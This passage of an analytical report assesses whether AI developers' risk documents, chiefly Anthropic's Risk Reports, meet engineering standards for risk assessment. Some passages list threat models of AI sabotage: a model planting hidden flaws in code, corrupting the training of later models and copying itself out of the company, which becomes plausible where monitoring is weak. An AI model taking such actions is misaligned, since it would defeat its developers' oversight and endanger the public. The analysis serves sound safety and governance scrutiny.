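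Adding detail can make a model look more accurate without making it so. This is the main worry about *false precision*, where people trust a figure more than the evidence justifies. An estimate of $12.4 million looks measured even if two of its inputs were guesses. Analysts can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of an AI-assisted pandemic this way, and people build such models to help prevent the pandemic that would test them.

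A range can also mislead. SaferAI's ranges describe experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how bad the worst year could be. Its models cover only the chosen scenarios and probably understate rare disasters. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current risk models are best read as lower bounds on risk, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs an upper bound to show that the risk is acceptable.

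### The same judgements without numbers

People who build risk models reply that a number with stated assumptions can be checked and corrected. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime. If the damage then stays flat, the model needs review. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage is much harder to prove wrong.

The ransomware studies give this reply mixed support. Lorenz and Fritz could trace the disagreement about ransoms to a badly worded question because the panels had written down numbers and reasons. The much larger disagreement about how many criminals would attack remained unexplained. The reply is strongest for crimes that happen every week. For rare attacks, researchers can't check the total, though they can check individual stages, for instance with an uplift trial, and test which inputs change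 the result most.

The other reply is that setting a capability threshold requires the same judgements. In the fraud example, the permitted uplift depended on how many attempts the regulator expected. A developer that publishes only a threshold has chosen one value from a plausible range without showing the range.

The fair concern that people will rely on a detailed model's exact output is a reason to publish a rough risk estimate, perhaps as a band, rather than no estimate. Choosing a threshold also arguably requires only a rough judgement about which side of a line the risk falls on.

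### Tenfold disagreements at two stages

Disagreements about the inputs to a risk estimate can multiply. Suppose experts agree that each successful attack costs $1 million, but their estimates range from 100 to 1,000 attempts a year and from 1% to 10% for the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss is $1 million a year if both values are at the bottom of their ranges and $100 million if both are at the top, so two tenfold disagreements produce a hundredfold difference in the estimate.

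The likely range may be narrower, because both values are seldom extreme at once. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the two uncertainties are independent and symmetrical on a log scale, the 90% range for the loss runs from about $2 million to $51 million, a factor of 26. But if the experts who expect many attempts also expect a high success rate, the range widens towards a factor of 100.

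Now suppose a safeguard would prevent 90% of the loss. Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the safeguard costs.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the loss exceeds | Decision for losses of $1–100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0.56 million | Buy it |
| $20 million | $22 million | Depends on who is right |
| $150 million | $167 million | Don't buy it |

In the first and last rows, the decision is the same across the full hundredfold range of disagreement. In the middle row, the decision changes within that range, and the model helps show what to investigate. If a trial found that the chance of success was at most 2%, the loss could not exceed $20 million, and the safeguard would not be worth its price. If the trial found 10%, the loss could still be anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, so the developer would also need better evidence about the number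 of attempts.

People can sometimes choose between safeguards without settling the size of the loss. If one safeguard halves the number of attempts and another, at the same price, cuts the chance of success by three quarters, the second prevents more harm for every loss estimate in the range. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about whole models, which can give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order. The ranking depends on knowing how well each safeguard works, and it could change if attackers found a way around the better one.

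## Whether developers' current documents are risk assessments

Outside researchers build most risk models of this kind. Developers publish their own accounts of risk, and in 2026 Anthropic began to call some of them Risk Reports. An engineer who wanted to know whether such a document was a risk assessment could look for five things:

1. a stated method for finding hazards
2. estimates of severity, exposure and likelihood
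3. a level of acceptable risk, chosen beforehand
4. thresholds that an outsider can trace back to that level
5. a judgement of the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguards.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to list required controls for each level of capability. GovAI describes the controls in the first version as meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate controls in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the lists for future models and made the promise conditional. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

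Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" for models that don't exist yet, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. For known chemical and biological weapons, for instance, the developer should argue convincingly that using its products or stealing its weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against theft and filters that are hard to trick, but it doesn't prescribe a particular filter.

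Safety engineers would probably welcome much of this, because a company can complete a list of controls and still have a dangerous product. An argument about risk is closer to a safety case. But judging the argument requires a standard, and "significantly more likely" is vague. If a model doubles a group's yearly chance of a successful attack from one in 10 million to one in 5 million, whether that is significant depends on how many such groups there are and how many people an attack would kill.

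Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

The argument depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose three developers each create the same yearly risk. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls by a third. The other two would each have to become 50% more dangerous to cancel out that reduction. That could happen if the paused company's customers and researchers moved to its competitors, but Anthropic doesn't estimate this effect in its policy.

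Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations once a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic had that case in mind when it changed the policy, though it says it remains free to pause.

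### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all its public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Under the policy, the report must include:

- how the company chose which threats to assess
- tests of the models' capabilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
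- the remaining absolute risk from each threat, after those safeguards
- the overall risk
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

The current document is much closer to a risk assessment than the older capability reports were. The company must discuss its safeguards together with its test results and judge what risk remains. It must also review decisions it made since the last report and acknowledge where its safeguards changed.

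The main gap is that the company does not compare the remaining risk with a limit set beforehand. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, instead decide whether the benefits justify that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help oversee the company, must also approve if the justification relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose risks anyway.

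A risk-benefit test is also weaker than the British rule that nuclear operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 100 units and its expected harm is 10. A safeguard that costs one unit would halve the harm. The model passes a risk-benefit test with or without the safeguard, but a nuclear operator in the same position would have to install it.

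### Four threats, rated in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the new policy. It rates the risk from four threats.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up dangerous technology | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
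| Better-funded groups make novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings rank the threats but don't "quantify risk", which Anthropic says its Risk Reports do. A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, or whether it covers a year or a model's lifetime.

The account of sabotage does include one figure. The company gives priority to sabotage that could increase the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. This expresses severity, but the size of the increase depends on the starting chance, which the company doesn't give there. An increase of half would add 0.5 percentage points to a 1% chance and five percentage points to a 10% chance.

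Anthropic treats likelihood better than the ratings suggest. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people check what they produce. It considers sabotage "highly plausible" if models do significant technical work with very little oversight, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on the monitoring. Anthropic therefore connects the risk to how people use a model as well as to what it can do, which is what Khlaaf and Myers West found missing from capability scores.

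For novel weapons, the assessment is much closer to a capability evaluation. This threat has the highest rating in the table, yet the only current safeguard in the summary is "ongoing capabilities monitoring". The company relied on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-funded team. Further safeguards would have achieved little if that judgement was right. If it was wrong, the filters designed for known weapons might have helped, though they were not aimed at this threat.

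The February report also defines absolute risk oddly. The policy uses the term for the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards, but the report uses it for the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This definition usefully stops a company from using its competitors' practices as an excuse. But if a company has better safeguards than the rest, its estimate will be lower than the risk people actually face.

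Anthropic concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as showing that safety practices are feasible and informing the world about AI. These benefits may be real, but they can't be measured in the same unit as the risks, and Anthropic both weighs them and profits from the result.

In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. METR found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument. It did not find that the risk was high, but an engineer would still send the assessment back because the rating depends on that argument.

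### A risk equation without numbers

The second report under the policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, has a more formal structure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how it treats *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is working towards something its developers would object to. The company defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown ones that would show up in a broad range of situations, and unknown ones that appear only in particular situations. The risk from each kind is a product:

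*risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss*

This is a proper risk equation, similar to the one for misuse, but Anthropic fills in the terms with words instead of numbers. In the headings of the August report, it describes severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz accepts the equation as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

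Readers could interpret these words very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 50%. Multiplying the first and third terms then gives 0.3% for the first reader and 2.5% for the second, about eight times as much. Suppose also that only one in 100 such models would ever cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe would then be between one in 33,000 and one in 4,000. Both figures are above the British regulator's upper limit of one in 100,000 a year for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people, though the figures may cover different periods.

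These readings are invented, and Anthropic might have much lower figures in mind. If so, it could have given a range such as "between one in 10,000 and one in a million". Even a range that wide would be more useful to a government than "low", and its width would make clear that it was an estimate rather than a measurement.

Anthropic's own argument implied a very low risk of catastrophic misalignment, but the company rated the risk "low", one step higher, because it had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited the recent break-ins during its hacking tests. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than its best public one. It had no plans to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly.

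Anthropic was right to raise the rating in response to bad news, but the break-ins also show how much a rating depends on what the company has noticed. The earliest break-in that Anthropic later found happened in January, before the February report rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. Mowshowitz makes a related point about the August report, which relies partly on the company's ability to notice misbehaviour in its records. Anthropic had run one set of tests 141,006 times with an internet connection it thought was closed, and discovered the mistake only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

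A similar problem affected the biology safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that contractors had used the company's models for 11 months without the bioweapon filters. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so an 11-month gap reported in August 2026 must have included February 2026. The February report listed real-time filters among the safeguards behind its rating for known weapons. The added exposure may have been modest, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But an assessment of residual risk has to describe the safeguards in use, and the February report apparently failed to do so.

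Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind, largely because Anthropic disclosed alarming things in the August report that it could have kept to itself. This counts in the company's favour, since without that disclosure readers could not have compared February's claims with what was actually happening.

### How Anthropic chose its hazards

Anthropic explains how it selects threats, and it breaks sabotage down into eight pathways, including a model planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training of later models, and copying itself out of the company. This is more systematic than a list of dangerous subjects, but the pathways are mostly things that a malicious model might do. An analyst using STPA, a hazard analysis method, would ask how each control could fail for any reason.

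The difference affects what the company assesses. The February report counted "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes work as a possible cause of sabotage. Mowshowitz reads the August report as excluding honest mistakes and sloppy code. On that reading, an agent that deleted an online retailer's records because it mistook them for test data would fall outside the misalignment threat, however much damage it did.

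Hacking by criminals is also missing from the main threats. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so it can argue that most cyberattacks are too small to qualify. Mowshowitz understands that argument but thinks a company has to deal with hacking in practice. The omission is awkward because Anthropic's most serious recent incidents were break-ins. It also means that even a perfect Risk Report would not cover all the severe risks from Anthropic's models. Anthropic does test and restrict hacking abilities, but it reports on this work elsewhere.

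The August report claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the listed pathways cover the danger well enough. Mowshowitz rejects this claim. If a company lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, its success with those eight is poor evidence about a ninth that it didn't list. Nuclear regulators learned the same thing from their list of design-basis accidents. Outside analysts could test the claim by listing hazards independently and counting how many the company had missed.

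### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other three developers have frameworks but nothing quite like a Risk Report. When a model reaches a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a report on the safeguards that includes an assessment of the deployment's residual risk. An internal advisory group then considers whether the safeguards are good enough, but the framework does not state how much residual risk is acceptable. A refusal rate like Astra's measures the safeguards, which is only part of judging residual risk.

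Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, derives *Critical Capability Levels* from threat modelling, by identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough for release. The revision also calls for the company to identify risks systematically and decide explicitly whether they are acceptable. In form, this is one of the closest matches to an engineer's procedure. But the company can decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the result, so the decision is not equivalent to a criterion set in advance.

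Meta's February 2025 framework works backwards from catastrophic outcomes to misuse scenarios, somewhat like a fault tree. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly without uniquely enabling the scenario, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate". Starting from harms rather than abilities is a good approach. But "moderate" describes how much the model helps, so the scale doesn't account for how many people would attempt the scenario.

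| What an engineer would look for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for finding hazards | Partly: stated criteria and listed pathways | Partly: a causal path to severe harm | Partly: threat modelling | Partly: scenarios worked back from outcomes |
| Severity, exposure and likelihood | Severity and likelihood, mostly in words | Severity in numbers | Severity in words | Severity through the chosen outcomes |
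| Acceptable risk stated beforehand | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Traceable thresholds | No | No | No | No |
| Residual risk judged | Yes, with a published rating for each threat | Yes, for each deployment | Yes, through a safety case | Yes, and weighed against benefits |

The bottom row is the most encouraging. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote as if developers went straight from a test to a safeguard, but by 2026 that no longer fully described what the four companies set out to do. The third and fourth rows support their criticism almost completely. These two rows are linked, because a threshold can't be traced back to an acceptable level of risk if no such level exists.

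SaferAI reached a similar result with a much longer checklist. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), its researchers used their own risk management scheme to score 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance, said which capabilities would make it pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

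The percentages should be read with some caution, because SaferAI marked the companies against its own idea of good practice and judged what they had written, not what they did. A company could raise its score by announcing a risk tolerance, even if it then ignored it. The scores also predate Anthropic's Risk Reports, which should improve its mark for residual risk, and its retreat from an unconditional commitment to pause, which should count against it. The 52% figure is perhaps the most informative, because it means that copying from competitors would not be enough and that, for many of the criteria, nobody in the industry has yet produced a good example.

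### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model had crossed CB-2, the second of its two biology thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.

Under the policy, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top universities. With the model, it would have to be able to complete the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so it doesn't shift with each new model.

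This threshold is much better specified than most. It identifies an attacker, what the attacker already has, the obstacle the model removes, and a level of harm. Anthropic narrowed it in May to focus on scarce expertise. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. A model might instead help by letting a team try far more designs than it otherwise could. The definition also now covers somewhat smaller disasters than in February, when the company was concerned with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

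In the system card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was above CB-1 and below CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, partly on the basis of an exercise in which participants used the model on difficult scientific projects that stood in for weapons work. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths. Graders then assessed the participants' reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the new system card.

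| Result | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Highest score for feasibility | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |

If participants had 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimates imply that the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast and Opus 5.5 made it about four times as fast. These estimates are opinions about what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a control group, but it seems clear that both models sped up the work.

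The feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision. A plan that experts rate at three out of 10 is unlikely to work as written, and a specialist's main contribution is knowing which ideas will work. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated the novelty of small variations and misjudged which technical details mattered. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. This suggests that expertise was still necessary, although experts may simply have got more from a model that would also have helped non-experts. Participants also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated the model's abilities.

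Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what result would have led to a different one. Speed nearly doubled, but feasibility stayed low. A reader can't predict what Anthropic will decide if the next model makes the work 15 times as fast and the best report still scores three, or if one report out of 20 scores seven. Mowshowitz worries that capabilities will improve modestly with each model until one overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and is not convinced that this method would reveal this beforehand.

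Anthropic could have reduced this problem by committing to a rule before the exercise. For example, it could have treated the threshold as crossed if any team without a specialist produced a report that scored at least six for feasibility. Such a rule would be somewhat arbitrary, and the company would need to be free to act earlier if other evidence was worrying. But it would be harder to explain away, and critics could have challenged the cutoff of six before anyone knew the scores.

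Even a perfect answer to the threshold question would leave most terms in the risk equation unknown, and those terms matter enormously for a harm of this size. Officially counted deaths from COVID-19 total about seven million. If a model created a one in 1,000 yearly chance of an equally deadly attack, the expected toll would be 7,000 deaths a year. At one in 100,000 it would be 70, though someone could describe either chance as low.

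Exposure depends on how the company releases the model, and Anthropic again released it in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded. The biology judgement applies to the model that both versions share, but the risk is presumably very different when millions of people use it with a filter than when a smaller number of approved laboratories use it without one.

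Vetting works well against the isolated novice in the first threshold, who has no laboratory to show. It may work less well against the attacker in the second, because a team with millions of dollars and several PhDs could look much like a legitimate biomedical company, and some members might already work for one. To estimate the residual risk, Anthropic would need to know how often its checks would catch such a team. It could test this by sending in fake applicants, much as American regulators test nuclear guards with mock attackers.

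The determination also affects which safeguards the company has to provide. Under its policy, a model above CB-2 needs protections at least as strong as the existing ones, applied to a wider range of biological work. Wrongly placing a model below the threshold could therefore leave some dangerous requests unfiltered, while wrongly placing it above would block useful research on vaccines and treatments. An engineer would set the test by comparing the harm from each error. If missing a dangerous model were 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should add the protections whenever it thought the model had more than about a 1% chance of being above the threshold. Anthropic expressed "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1, and the decision depends heavily on whether that meant 1% or 20%.
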